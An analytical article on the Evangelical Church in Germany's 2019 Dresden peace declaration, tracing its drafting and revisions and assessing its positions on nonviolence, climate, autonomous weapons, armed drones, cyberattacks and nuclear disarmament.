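# The 2019 Dresden peace declaration of the Evangelical Church in Germany and its call to ban autonomous weapons

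## What did the synod adopt in Dresden, and how did the text come about?

On 13 November 2019, the synod of the Evangelical Church in Germany (Evangelische Kirche in Deutschland, EKD) ended its annual meeting in Dresden by adopting a seven-page declaration on peace, *Kirche auf dem Weg der Gerechtigkeit und des Friedens* ("Church on the Path of Justice and Peace"). The declaration puts nonviolent ways of handling conflict ahead of military ones and ties peace to climate protection and fairness within society. It also calls for a ban under international law on autonomous weapons outside human control, for mainly civil and defensive protection against cyberattacks, and for steps towards signing the 2017 United Nations treaty that bans nuclear weapons.

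The EKD is a federation of 20 regional Protestant churches, some Lutheran, some Reformed and some "United", which combine the two traditions. In 2019 it had 21.1 million members in roughly 14,000 congregations. The synod governs it together with a 15-member Council and a Church Conference of regional church leaders. According to the EKD's *We need a debate on peace ethics*, a press release from the opening day, the synod had 120 members. It passes the budget and the church's laws, sets guidelines for the Council and drafts declarations on current issues. German news agencies often call it the church parliament.

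A declaration (in German a *Kundgebung*) is weaker than a church law. The synod uses it to state publicly where the church stands, but it does not bind the German government, and Protestants do not have to agree with it. Accordingly, the synod "calls on" and "appeals to" the government, and "pledges" things only on the church's own behalf. Renke Brahms, the Council's commissioner for peace, told the members that such a text is always both a commitment within the church and a contribution to political debate outside it; his speech is in the synod documentation, EKD (2019). In the opening paragraphs, the synod also limited its own authority, reasoning that what people do for peace always falls short of the peace of God, so nobody should treat a political position as sacred, including the church's own.

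Irmgard Schwaetzer, the synod's president, told the members on the first day that the church should speak for peace with a prophetic voice while remaining a partner politicians can talk to. The two aims are in tension, and much of the argument in Dresden was about how to balance them.

### Just peace and the 2007 memorandum

The declaration builds on a longer peace memorandum that the EKD's Council published in 2007, *Aus Gottes Frieden leben – für gerechten Frieden sorgen* (roughly, "Living from God's peace, caring for just peace"). German soldiers were by then serving in Afghanistan, the wars in the former Yugoslavia were recent, and the church needed to decide when, if ever, such military missions were right.

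The memorandum's guiding idea is just peace. The older Christian doctrine of just war sets out when a war may be legitimate, whereas just peace starts from the peace people want and works back to what it requires. According to the EKD summary of the memorandum, this idea has three consequences. Nonviolent, civil means of dealing with conflict have clear priority. Peace depends on justice and law, so an absence of fighting is not enough. Military force is legitimate only as *rechtserhaltende Gewalt* (law-preserving force), used as a last resort and under strict criteria to uphold law.

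The official English translation, the EKD's *Church on the Path of Justice and Peace*, renders this term as "lawful use of force", which omits the requirement that the force serve to protect the law itself. Heinrich Bedford-Strohm, the Bavarian bishop who chaired the Council, made a similar distinction in his report to the synod when he said that a country's strategic or economic interests can never justify military action. He was thinking instead of cases like Rwanda in 1994, where the United Nations refused to let its soldiers use their weapons to stop the genocide.

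The synod restated the 2007 position and added a sentence, missing from the first draft, saying that using force is always a defeat and raises the question of whether everyone did all they could beforehand to prevent the conflict. Bedford-Strohm had said almost the same on the opening day. On its face, the declaration therefore keeps the memorandum's order of priority and its narrow exception, although critics soon disputed whether the rest of the text is consistent with that exception.

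### What the synod thought had changed

Twelve years on, Brahms held that the memorandum was still valid but needed developing. The EKD text names ten changes since 2007:

- Climate change is taking away people's means of living, which more and more often leads to violent conflict and migration.
- Social and economic inequality across the world is widening.
- Great powers and neighbouring states are getting drawn into what began as internal conflicts.
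- International terrorism has altered conflicts and made them worse.
- Military budgets are climbing.
- Military missions meant to end human rights abuses have disappointed.
- Hybrid warfare (open force mixed with covert means), warfare in cyberspace, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and automated and partially autonomous weapons all raise basic ethical questions.
- The international order based on common rules is in crisis, and great powers are giving up arms control treaties.
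- In many regions states are falling apart.
- Public life is growing rougher, in word and in deed.

The synod gives no references for these points, and some are so broad that it is hard to say what would count against them. The first had support from a specialist, Kira Vinke of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who spoke to the members on 11 November. She described how heat and drought intensify competition for pasture and farmland, and how smouldering disputes then turn into armed ones. On weapons, the English version has "autonomous" where the German has the weaker word *automatisierte*, "automated".

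The draft had also mentioned a growing danger of pandemics as a result of globalisation, but the final list, adopted in November 2019, does not include it.

### Two years of preparation

In November 2017 the synod decided to make peace the main theme of its autumn 2019 meeting. Its presidium then appointed a preparatory group of 27 people from peace work, academic theology, the EKD's synod, regional synods and partner churches. The group met four times. At a consultation in Wittenberg in September 2018 it sorted its topics under the heading "On the way to a church of justice and peace". With this phrase the group took up the World Council of Churches' call, made at its 2013 assembly in Busan, South Korea, for churches to join a "pilgrimage of justice and peace". Several German regional churches had already used similar titles for their own resolutions.

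After Wittenberg, working groups wrote passages on each topic, and an editorial team combined them into a first draft. The preparatory group discussed it, the presidium sent comments, and the revised text went to the synod as paper VI/1.

There was plenty of material to draw on. In 2014 the Council had commissioned a research project on just peace from FEST, a Protestant research institute in Heidelberg, which produced 20 volumes. In June 2019 the Protestant aid agency Brot für die Welt took eleven synod members to Kenya to meet local groups working on violence prevention. In September 2019 the EKD's church office published a reader of essays and sent it to synod members. When Brahms presented the draft, he pointed them to the relevant essays for each section. The journalist Philipp Gessler, whose report the EKD documentation reprints, wrote that the church had never spent so long preparing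 a synod declaration.

Brahms introduced the draft on 11 November and spoke openly about its compromises. He said the text was long but could not have been shorter. Some members of the drafting group had wanted nonviolence to be the only option, but the text made it only a priority. Others had doubted that peace within German society belonged in the same text as war. The group had kept its discussion of the role of religions brief to avoid complicating the text further, and had concentrated on Europe's responsibilities because the crisis of the whole international order seemed beyond what it could address.

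The next afternoon, Matthias Rogg, an army colonel, history professor and member of the synod, stood up in uniform and asked for a fundamental revision of the draft. He had substantive objections on weapons and on the protection of threatened populations. According to Gessler, other members complained that the draft lacked theological depth, was too long, or went too far into military details that were not the church's to judge. The synod referred it to a committee, which had about a day to produce a new version.

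### From the draft to the adopted text

The committee version, paper VI/10, addressed the complaint about theology more fully than the others. The draft had opened with the peaceful revolution of 1989 in East Germany. The committee added three paragraphs on the peace of God before this, and took much of the wording, in places sentence for sentence, from a lecture that Jochen Cornelius-Bundschuh, the bishop of Baden, had given to the synod on the Monday. The warning against making political positions sacred comes from that lecture. Critics had also complained about the draft's length, but the committee version is longer, with 305 numbered lines compared with 275.

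The committee also moved climate and development from the fifth and last chapter to the second, and put weapons at the end. The new order reflected the importance given to climate. Schwaetzer told journalists after the vote that the focus on climate justice had been necessary, and the EKD's press release on the adoption began with climate and covered autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and nuclear arms only further down.

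On 13 November the full synod made some last changes before adopting the text. It changed the title from "on the way to a church of justice and peace" to a church already on that path, which Brahms had named as his hope for the meeting. It restored a sentence from the draft that the committee had dropped, which said that religions must never be a cause of hatred or war. It also altered passages on nuclear weapons. Neither the press release nor that day's reports from the news agencies epd and dpa give a vote count.

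| Stage | Date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | November 2017 | Synod chooses peace as its theme for 2019 |
| Consultation | September 2018 | Preparatory group sorts the topics in Wittenberg |
| Reader | September 2019 | Church office publishes essays for the members |
| Draft (VI/1) | 11 November 2019 | Brahms presents it to the synod |
| Committee version (VI/10) | 12–13 November 2019 | Committee rewrites the draft |
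| Declaration | 13 November 2019 | Synod amends and adopts the text |

### The first four chapters

In the opening chapter, on nonviolence, the synod first claims that experience shows people, communities and states can deal with conflicts in every area of social and political life without violence, and that tested methods for doing so exist. It then calls on politicians to overcome military force and the instruments of war. The committee struck the words "step by step" from the draft of this appeal, which makes it sound more absolute, but the synod does not say how anyone should carry it out. The synod offers the maxim "If you want peace, prepare for peace", reversing the Latin saying that whoever wants peace should prepare for war. It also promises to strengthen the training and deployment of professional peace workers and asks for reliable funding for research on peace and conflict.

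The synod also asks the federal government to spend at least two percent of gross domestic product on development, on fighting the causes of violence, on crisis prevention and nonviolent conflict work, and on rebuilding after wars. The figure mirrors NATO's target of two percent of GDP for defence, which President Donald Trump had been pressing Germany to meet. The synod does not mention the NATO target in this passage, but epd made the connection in its report on the adoption, and few German readers in 2019 would have missed it. The demand works well as rhetoric, since it implies that the country should be willing to pay as much for preventing wars as for soldiers, but it is thin as a budget proposal. The synod sets no date and does not say how much Germany already spent on these purposes, or whether the money should be added to the defence target or replace it.

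The standard for the chapter on climate and development is the 17 development goals that the United Nations adopted in 2015. The synod warns that, on present trends, the world will reach only three of the goals' 169 targets. It calls climate justice indispensable for peace, since those who contribute least to global warming suffer most from it. The draft had proposed a faster exit from coal, a socially acceptable price on carbon dioxide, and a compulsory animal welfare label to reduce the consumption of cheap meat. The committee replaced these proposals with a call on the government to meet the climate targets in its coalition agreement and to pay its share of international climate finance, including compensation for damage. The synod also commits the church to stricter climate protection in its own work.

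On peace within society, the synod says that low wages, jobs moving elsewhere, poverty in old age and rising rents cause fears that give populism and extremism an opening. It names antisemitism, hostility to Islam and the far right as growing strains. Its remedies are modest and mostly local. It wants congregations to host discussions, especially in the countryside, and schools to teach more about peace and democracy.

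In the fourth chapter, the synod praises the European Union for reconciling former enemies and says its strength lies in diplomacy, mediation and reconstruction. It wants the EU to fund such work much better, make its trade and farming policies fair, resume sea rescue in the Mediterranean and open safe, legal routes for refugees. It also asks for stricter control of arms exports across the EU, and the committee added a call for a German law on arms exports. The synod says that arms exports to crisis regions undermine the international peace order, as does military cooperation with states outside NATO that disregard human rights and democracy.

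## What does the declaration say about autonomous weapons, and what happened to armed drones?

The fifth and last chapter of the declaration is about weapons. It begins with autonomous weapons, which it covers in one paragraph and two demands. This passage changed a good deal in the two days between the draft and the vote, and a demand to give up armed drones was removed.

### The argument in the adopted text

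The synod opens by saying that automated, partially autonomous and unmanned weapons pose a new challenge for peace ethics, but it concedes that armies also use them to protect soldiers and civilians from danger. The EKD text does not define these terms. In common usage, an automated weapon reacts to a signal according to fixed rules. A partially autonomous weapon carries out some steps by itself, such as tracking a target, and leaves others to a person. An unmanned weapon has nobody on board, so a drone that a pilot steers from a ground station is unmanned but not autonomous.

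The synod weighs several risks against the protective use. One is that armies will resort to force more readily. The synod does not explain why, but the usual reasoning is that a government holds back less when none of its own soldiers can die. Another is the *Entgrenzung* of war, literally the removal of its limits. The draft had referred here to war as limited by international law, so the drafters evidently had legal limits in mind. The synod also says it is completely unresolved who controls a military action and who is responsible for its consequences.

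The synod says these risks grow as weapons become more autonomous. This is convincing for responsibility, since the more a machine decides, the harder it is to find a person who made the decision. It is less obvious that autonomy increases the readiness to use force. A remotely piloted drone already keeps the attacker's soldiers out of danger, and more autonomy adds little to that, though it lets an army send many more aircraft because each one no longer needs a pilot. The synod adds that the risks of autonomous and partially autonomous systems would also touch elementary questions of human dignity.

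The synod wants international law to prohibit autonomous weapons that are "der menschlichen Kontrolle entzogen" (removed from human control), and appeals to the German government to work for a binding ban. It also supports Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of non-governmental organisations that has campaigned since 2013 for a treaty to keep the use of force under human control. Brahms was pleased with the result. In *Renke Brahms* (2019), a press release from the Konferenz für Friedensarbeit im Raum der EKD, a Protestant peace network, he said after the vote that the church now had a very clear position on outlawing autonomous weapons.

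Here too, the translators of the EKD's official English version wrote "autonomous" for "automated", which changes the argument. In the German original, the synod grants that automated weapons can protect people and asks for a ban on autonomous ones. In the translation, it seems to grant that autonomous weapons protect soldiers and civilians, and then to ask for a ban on them a few lines later. The translators also turned *Entgrenzung* into "deterritorialisation", which keeps only the geographical sense of the word.

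### How the wording changed

| | Draft | Committee version | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses of the weapons | Reconnaissance, warding off danger, faster reactions, efficiency | Warding off danger, and so protecting soldiers and civilians | The same, with "also" |
| Call for a ban | Autonomous weapons | Autonomous weapons "removed from human control" | As in the committee version |
| Stop Killer Robots | Support | Support | Support |
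| Armed drones | Give them up | No mention | No mention |
| Lack of ethical debate | Complaint | No mention | No mention |

The draft listed warding off danger as one of several military purposes. The committee cut the others and explained warding off danger as the protection of people, so its version, read literally, leaves these weapons no other purpose. The full synod corrected this by adding the word *auch* (also).

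Colonel Rogg's speech probably led to the change. According to Gessler's report in the EKD documentation, Rogg asked the synod not to support the ban because the Bundeswehr, Germany's armed forces, might still need such systems in certain situations, apparently above all to protect itself. The committee kept the ban but added his reason to the paragraph before it.

The committee's limit on the ban is harder to interpret because German puts a comma before every relative clause. The phrase about human control may restrict the ban to autonomous weapons that nobody controls any longer. Or it may define autonomous weapons as weapons that nobody controls, in which case it doesn't narrow the ban.

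The broader reading has some support. When Brahms introduced the draft, which contained an unqualified ban, he already described autonomous weapons as those where a person can no longer decide or share in the decision. In the second half of the same sentence, the synod asks the government for a binding ban on autonomous weapons systems without qualification, and its support for Stop Killer Robots is also unqualified.

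On the other hand, the new phrase closely resembles one the government was already using. In their 2018 coalition agreement, the Christian Democrats and Social Democrats rejected autonomous weapons that are "der Verfügung des Menschen entzogen" (removed from human command) and said they wanted to outlaw them worldwide. If the committee meant the narrower sense, it was asking the government for roughly what the coalition parties had promised, which would have made the demand easier to accept but less useful as pressure.

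The committee also deleted the drafters' complaint that these risks had received too little broad ethical debate. Sigurd Rink, the Protestant bishop for the armed forces, had just told the magazine *Publik-Forum* that the churches themselves had not yet thought enough about what it means that artificial intelligence will let future weapons operate autonomously, epd reported on 8 November. He called for agreements on such weapons and an up-to-date military ethics, and saw it as part of the churches' job to help develop both.

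Brahms, too, told the members that the ethical questions raised by autonomous weapons and cyberwar needed much more work. The preparatory group had decided to contribute anyway because the technology was developing so fast. He thought it better to outlaw autonomous weapons now than decades later, in view of the consequences. He referred the members to an essay in the reader by Ines-Jacqueline Werkner, a political scientist at FEST, and to three volumes from the institute's project on just peace. The declaration's paragraph on autonomous weapons cites no research and gives no example of a weapon, so it can be interpreted in quite different ways.

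### The case against armed drones

The drafters wanted to give up armed drones because responsibility for what the drones do is hard to assign and because the drones are forerunners of autonomous weapons. In his speech, Brahms kept the point about autonomous weapons, left out responsibility, and added another reason, the United States' "excessive" use of armed drones.

The argument about responsibility is the weakest of these. A remotely piloted drone has a pilot who fires and a commander who gives permission, and there is often a video of the attack. It can be unclear how responsibility is divided between them and the analysts who identified the target, but they are all people whom a court can in principle question. The problem that the synod calls completely unsolved begins when software makes the choice.

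The American example is an argument about policy. The United States had used drones to kill suspects far from any battlefield, but a German army under stricter rules would not have to do the same. The drafters could reply that a cheap weapon with no risk to the attacker makes such a policy tempting for any government. This is the argument that drones lower the threshold for using force. It is probably the better objection, although the drafters did not list it among their reasons.

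The forerunner argument is stronger. A drone can keep the same airframe, sensors and missiles when software takes over the choice of target, and operators have a strong motive to allow this when an enemy jams the radio link. But if a ban on autonomous weapons worked, an army could keep piloted drones without making them autonomous. The drafters must have doubted that such a ban would hold on its own, or thought it would come too late. Neither view is unreasonable, but they did not argue for either.

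The declaration does not specify who should give up armed drones. The Bundeswehr had none in 2019, so for Germany the demand meant not acquiring any.

The committee's paper presents the new wording without explaining why the demand about armed drones was cut, and Gessler reports no speech about drones in particular. Two complaints from the debate would explain the cut. Rogg's point about self-protection applies to armed drones at least as well as to autonomous weapons. Other members had objected to military details that they felt were not the church's to judge, and a demand about one type of aircraft could easily be seen as such a detail. Only the word "unmanned" remains in the adopted text, in a sentence about the protective use and risks of such systems.

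The cut attracted little attention at first. The AGDF, an association of Christian peace service organisations, criticised the declaration on the day of the vote without mentioning drones. Martina Fischer, who had worked on the preparation on behalf of Brot für die Welt, wrote that the disputed parts of the draft mainly concerned nuclear weapons.

The peace campaigner Ulrich Frey objected in Neue Entspannungspolitik's *Kommentar zur Kundgebung der Synode der Evangelischen Kirche in Deutschland vom 13.11.2019*. He pointed out that the drone demand was gone and criticized the sentence on protection. He argued that this sentence gradually makes it politically easier to introduce such weapons, because it suggests that they need not endanger civilians and can even help them.

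This is somewhat unfair to the text, since the synod goes straight on to the risks, but it was a fairly good political forecast. Five weeks after the vote in Dresden, the defence committee of the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, reported on a motion from the liberal FDP to buy armed drones, whose title presents the purchase as a way to strengthen the protection of soldiers. As the Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Verteidigungsausschusses* (2019) summarises the motion, parliament has a special responsibility because the Bundeswehr is under its authority, and this includes the best possible protection for soldiers on missions abroad. A member of parliament who wanted to support the motion could now find much the same reasoning in a church declaration on peace, which did not demand giving up the drones.

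### How much human control is enough?

The call for a ban depends on what counts as human control. Suppose a gun system guards a military camp against rockets. Its radar detects a rocket, a computer works out where the rocket will land, and the gun fires if that point is inside the camp. This takes seconds, so nobody can consider each shot. The soldiers make their decisions earlier, when they switch the system on and mark out the airspace it may fire into. An operator can also stop it.

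Suppose a small armed drone circles over a town, compares the people below with a stored profile (adult, carrying a rifle, near a certain building) and attacks anyone who matches. Here, too, people made decisions earlier, when they wrote the profile, chose the town and launched the drone. An operator may also be able to call it back.

If human control requires only that someone set the terms and could step in, both weapons are under human control and the ban covers neither. If a person must approve every attack, neither weapon meets the requirement. The synod would then be banning the kind of rocket defence whose protective value it has just acknowledged, at least if such a system counts as autonomous. The members presumably wanted to allow the gun and forbid the drone, but the phrase "removed from human control" does not distinguish between them.

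Other features distinguish the gun from the drone. The gun fires at objects it can recognise by their speed and path, in a small area, for as long as the soldiers leave it on. The drone has to classify people, and whether someone with a rifle is a fighter, a farmer or a soldier trying to surrender depends on circumstances that a target profile leaves out. Along these lines, the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that states prohibit autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict, and restrict the others by type of target, area, duration and situation. This proposal is more precise than the synod's wording and probably close to what many synod members had in mind.

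The appeal to human dignity raises a similar difficulty. The synod does not spell out the argument, but it is usually that a machine cannot understand what it means to kill someone, so a person killed because of a calculation has died without anyone considering whether that should happen. This is a serious objection to the drone over the town, but it hardly applies to the gun, because the gun shoots at rockets.

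Whether the argument about dignity also applies to partially autonomous systems depends on which part the machine has taken over. If a soldier decides to attack a particular person and software only keeps the missile on course, someone has considered the killing. If software produces a list of targets and an officer approves each one within seconds, the officer is formally in control but may not have given the killing the consideration that dignity seems to require. The synod mentions dignity for both autonomous and partially autonomous systems but asks for a ban only on the autonomous ones. It may have meant to raise a question about partially autonomous systems without answering it. The German verb is in the conditional, which suggests some caution.

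The protective use of these weapons does little to weaken the case for banning machines that choose human targets, because stopping a rocket does not require such a machine. It weakens the case more if people treat protection as a property of the weapon, but the same armed drone can cover a patrol and later attack a house. Defensive systems also make fatal mistakes. During the Iraq war in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Human operators were present, but they had little time and relied on a system that had misidentified the aircraft. A ban on weapons outside human control would not have covered these shootdowns, although they involve the same questions of control and responsibility that the synod called unsolved.

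### Autonomous weapons and drones since 2019

When the synod voted, a group of government experts had been discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2017 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a result. In the week of the vote, the members endorsed eleven guiding principles for autonomous weapons, which are not legally binding. One principle is that humans must remain responsible for decisions on the use of weapons, since accountability cannot pass to machines.

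Germany was more cautious than the synod, which called for a binding ban. In 2017 Germany and France proposed a political declaration as a first step. In 2022 they and five other European countries suggested that states outlaw autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulate the rest. The description of the outlawed weapons is close to the synod's wording but even easier to evade. Somebody launches every weapon, so a government can nearly always deny that its own system is *completely* outside human control.

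Because the Geneva talks moved slowly, supporters of a treaty also turned to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto. In December 2023, 152 states voted for a resolution asking Secretary-General António Guterres to collect governments' views on autonomous weapons. A year later, 166 states voted for a resolution to hold consultations in New York, which took place in May 2025. Germany voted for both resolutions. Guterres had called for a binding treaty by 2026. The Geneva group was asked only to work out elements of a possible agreement for the convention's review conference that year, and its mandate left open whether the agreement would be binding.

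Germany moved away from the draft's position on armed drones. The decision was still open when Frey returned to the subject in *Kampfdrohnen!?* (2021). After a hearing in the Bundestag's defence committee on 5 October 2020, he expected parliament to approve the drones before the end of its term and called for sharp protest from the churches and the peace movement. But the Social Democrats withheld their agreement in December 2020, saying that the public debate had not gone far enough.

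That only delayed the decision. In late 2021 the Social Democrats formed a government with the Greens and the FDP, and the three parties agreed to allow armed drones under binding conditions. They said the drones would help protect soldiers on missions abroad, and in the same agreement they rejected extrajudicial killings, including those by drone. In April 2022, a few weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Bundestag committees approved missiles for the Heron TP drones that the Bundeswehr leases from Israel.

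In 2025 the defence ministry ordered loitering munitions for trials, small drones that search for a target and destroy themselves when they hit it. One of the suppliers, the German company Helsing, advertises that its HX-2 can search for, recognise and attack a target without a continuous data link. The company also says a human operator stays "in or on the loop" for all critical decisions, which can mean that the operator has to approve an attack or can only stop it.

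## What does it ask for on cyberwar and nuclear weapons, and why were peace groups disappointed?

After autonomous weapons, the chapter covers cyberattacks and nuclear weapons, and the committee removed demands from these parts of the draft too. Few people minded the changes on cyberattacks, but on the day of the vote the church's own peace groups protested against those on nuclear weapons.

### Cyberattacks

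The synod says cyberattacks differ fundamentally from conventional warfare. They happen in virtual space and seem "completely bloodless", but can have dramatic effects if they hit the power or water supply. Many states have responded by creating military cyber commands, including Germany in 2017. The synod wants these commands to follow the rule of law, answer to public bodies and work with civilian agencies.

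The declaration puts more weight on resilience, meaning infrastructure that can withstand an attack, and on arrangements for restoring it afterwards. The committee added the part about restoration, which is sensible because no defence stops every attack. The drafters had described all this as primarily a civilian task. The committee changed that to a task for politics and business, which fits a country where private companies run much of the electricity and telephone network. However, the change removed the contrast with the military.

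The EKD text calls on Germany to strengthen mainly civil structures and defensive measures, and to work in the United Nations for a binding international law on cyberspace, based on ethical criteria.

The drafters had been blunter. They opposed any purely military structure for cyber defence and wanted Germany to strengthen its defences instead of reacting offensively to attacks. Their slogan was "zu rüsten ohne aufzurüsten", roughly "to arm without an arms build-up". The issue was in dispute in 2019, when the government was considering whether to let German agencies "hack back", that is, break into an attacker's computers and disable them. The drafters did not use one good argument against this, which is that attackers often work through other people's machines, so a counterattack may hit a company or hospital that does not know its server is involved. The adopted wording does not exclude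 hacking back, since a government can strengthen its defences and still do it.

The demand for a new law is vague. Ulrich Frey, who had criticised the passage on drones, asked which ethical criteria the synod meant. It is also unclear what a new treaty should add. UN expert groups had already agreed in 2013 and 2015 that existing international law applies in cyberspace, and the 2015 group added a voluntary rule against damaging other countries' critical infrastructure. Russia wanted a new treaty, while Western governments mostly preferred to apply existing law. The synod may have had good reasons for wanting binding rules, but it did not state them. States have still not agreed on a treaty about their cyber operations against one another.

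### Nuclear weapons: from 1959 to 2019

Brahms reminded the members that the church had been dealing with nuclear weapons since the 1950s and had at times almost split over them. In the late 1950s, West German Protestants argued over whether the new Bundeswehr should have nuclear-capable weapons. A commission that included the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker looked for a position that would keep both sides in one church, and published the Heidelberg Theses in 1959. The Theses recognise the refusal to bear arms as a Christian course of action. The eighth thesis says that the church must also recognise trying to secure peace in freedom through the existence of nuclear weapons as a Christian course that is "heute noch" (still today) possible.

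Protestants have argued about the word "noch" ever since. It meant that nuclear deterrence, the threat of nuclear retaliation to keep an enemy from attacking, was acceptable only provisionally, but the commission did not say for how long.

In the 2007 memorandum, the Council took the view that Protestant peace ethics could no longer regard threatening to use nuclear weapons as legitimate self-defence. But the Council did not agree on the political consequences. The journalist Claudia Keller, whose article the EKD documentation reprints, wrote that in 2007 the church had not yet been able to agree to campaign for a ban.

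The synod did agree in Dresden. Its declaration repeats the sentence from 2007, names a world without nuclear weapons as the goal and acknowledges that the way there is disputed. It then says that only outlawing and banning these weapons under international law will build enough pressure to abolish them, and calls the nuclear ban treaty overdue.

The treaty forbids its members to develop, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or to let another country station them on their territory. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it. Germany did not take part in the negotiations. Voting to adopt a treaty does not bind a state to it, and several people writing about the synod mistook the 122 for signatories. Six weeks before the synod, 79 states had signed and 32 had ratified, according to the AGDF's press release *EKD-Synode in Dresden soll Atomwaffen ächten* (2019).

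The claim that *only* a ban creates enough pressure is a strong one. Colonel Rogg had asked in the debate whether a world without nuclear weapons would really be safer. Bedford-Strohm answered with the example of chemical weapons, whose numbers fell massively after states outlawed them. The comparison is only partly helpful, because the United States and Russia, which had the largest chemical stockpiles, joined that ban and destroyed their weapons, whereas no nuclear-armed state has joined the nuclear ban treaty. Nuclear arsenals also shrank by about four fifths between the mid-1980s and 2019 without a ban, through agreements between Washington and Moscow and through unilateral cuts. A defender of the synod could reply that the arsenals were reduced but not abolished, and that those agreements were now breaking down. That is a fair case for trying a ban as well, but it does not show that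 only a ban could work.

### What the committee took out and the synod put back

| | Draft | Committee version | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear ban treaty | Concrete steps to sign and ratify | Concrete steps towards signing, which presuppose talks | As in the committee version |
| Nuclear-free zone in Europe | Work for it | No mention | No mention |
| US warheads at Büchel | Negotiate their removal | No mention | A cause for unease, but no demand |
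| Deterrence | No longer seems effective | No mention | No mention |
| Budapest Memorandum | No mention | No mention | Its breach is a massive setback |

The phrase "concrete steps", which can sound like the committee's way of softening the demand, was already in the draft. The committee's real changes were to drop ratification, the act by which a state binds itself to a treaty, and to add the talks. The synod says that its demand presupposes talks and negotiations with Germany's partners in NATO, the European Union and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), on four subjects:

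- developing the ban treaty further, especially its procedures for checking compliance;
- a worldwide halt to the modernisation of nuclear weapons;
- promises by nuclear-armed states not to use these weapons against states without them, or threaten to;
- new efforts at disarmament and arms control.

Each of these is reasonable in itself, but as preparation for signing they are a problem, because the synod does not say whether the talks have to succeed, or by when. A government that did not want to sign could keep talking indefinitely and still say that it was following the church's advice.

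The choice of partners is also odd. Germany's NATO allies had rejected the treaty, so they were unlikely to help improve it. A worldwide halt to modernisation would have to include China, India and Pakistan, which belong to none of the three organisations.

Büchel is an air base in the Eifel hills in western Germany where the United States keeps nuclear bombs, up to 20 by most outside estimates in 2019. German pilots train to drop them in a war if the American president authorizes it, an arrangement NATO calls nuclear sharing. The drafters wanted the government to begin negotiating the removal of the bombs within NATO as a first step. The committee cut this point entirely. On the last day, the full synod restored the mention of Büchel in a sentence saying that the nuclear threat from German soil "kann uns nicht ruhig lassen" (cannot leave us at ease), but the sentence did not call for any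 action.

The other sentence added that day concerns Ukraine. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect Ukraine's borders as it gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory. Russia broke the promise when it annexed Crimea in 2014. The synod calls the breach a massive setback for nuclear disarmament but does not name Russia.

This is true, but it makes the synod's case harder. Many people concluded from Russia's annexation of Crimea that Ukraine should have kept the weapons. The memorandum also included a promise not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, so it was partly the kind of agreement the synod recommends in its third subject for talks. Russia had not broken that promise, but after 2014 a state would have reason to question such promises. The synod does not discuss this.

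The committee also strengthened the text in places. It called nuclear weapons an "existential" threat and added the word "ban" to the sentence on outlawing them. It also dropped the drafters' argument that several wars between the nuclear powers India and Pakistan disproved the idea that nuclear weapons protect a country from conventional attack. This was a poor example, because only one of those wars, over Kargil in 1999, came after both countries had tested nuclear weapons. The synod kept the general claim, for which Argentina's 1982 invasion of the British Falkland Islands would have been a better example. Supporters of deterrence would answer that nuclear weapons are meant to prevent attacks that threaten a country's survival, and that neither Kargil nor the Falklands was such an attack.

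### The figure of 16,000 warheads

All three versions say there are still about 16,000 nuclear warheads in the world, but that figure was out of date. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), whose yearly estimates are a standard reference, put the total at about 13,865 at the start of 2019. Its estimates were last near 16,000 in 2014 and 2015.

The error matters a little, because the synod uses the number in the same sentence as its claim that there has been no disarmament under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty in recent years. The nuclear powers that belong to the treaty promised in it to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. The total number of warheads had fallen by more than 2,000 in five years, but much of the decline came from dismantling warheads that the American and Russian forces had already retired, and all the nuclear powers were modernising the rest.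 The synod would have been more accurate if it had said that disarmament was slowing and new weapons were replacing old ones.

### The critics and Brahms's reply

In September 2019, before the synod met, the AGDF's members unanimously asked it to adopt a resolution for outlawing nuclear weapons, to call on the government to sign the ban treaty immediately, and to reject the view that deterrence is "still today" an ethically defensible security policy. The words "still today" were aimed at the Heidelberg Theses.

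The AGDF said on the day of the vote that it was disappointed. Its chair, Christine Busch, welcomed the priority for nonviolence and the passages on climate and Europe. But she said that the EKD and its representatives had been much clearer on nuclear weapons in earlier statements, and that the synod had avoided plainly demanding the removal of the American ones. Jan Gildemeister, the managing director, said that the synod had caved in politically and that the text now mentioned only developing the treaty and halting modernisation. He was wrong on one point, since the synod does ask for steps towards signing the treaty.

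Busch, who had been in the preparatory group, gave a better version of the argument in an essay that the EKD documentation also reprints. She did not object to the four subjects, but thought that a long series of negotiations without deadlines suited the government, which did not intend to join the ban treaty and saw it as a rival to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. She called the sentence on Büchel "folgenlose Lyrik" (poetry without consequences).

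Martina Fischer of Brot für die Welt was milder in her criticism. She wrote the day after the vote that the synod had indicated only a non-binding direction on the ban treaty and had not met the church peace movement's expectations. She still thought the declaration as a whole could become an important reference for peace work.

Frey was more concerned about deterrence. The draft had said that deterrence no longer seemed effective in a world with several competing powers and more nuclear states. The synod's declaration does not use the word "deterrence". Frey therefore concludes in *Die Rückkehr des „Sowohl als Auch“ in der Atomfrage* ("The return of 'both-and' on the nuclear question", 2020) that the "still" of 1959 applies again.

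He had some reason to worry. Ines-Jacqueline Werkner had argued in the reader sent to all members that the "still" should be read as a condition, so that deterrence can be ethically defensible if states tie it to arms control and disarmament. Frey replied that the condition was not met because arms control was stagnating or being abandoned. He seems to be right about 2019. That August, the United States left the INF Treaty, which banned American and Russian land-based intermediate-range missiles, after accusing Russia of violating it.

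Frey's conclusion from the silence goes too far, though. The synod quotes the 2007 sentence that rejects nuclear threats as legitimate self-defence, and deterrence is a nuclear threat, so the declaration does not bring back the position of 1959. Besides, the deleted sentence said that deterrence does not work, not that it is wrong. By staying silent, the synod left open, as the Council had in 2007, whether a country may keep nuclear weapons while it works to abolish them.

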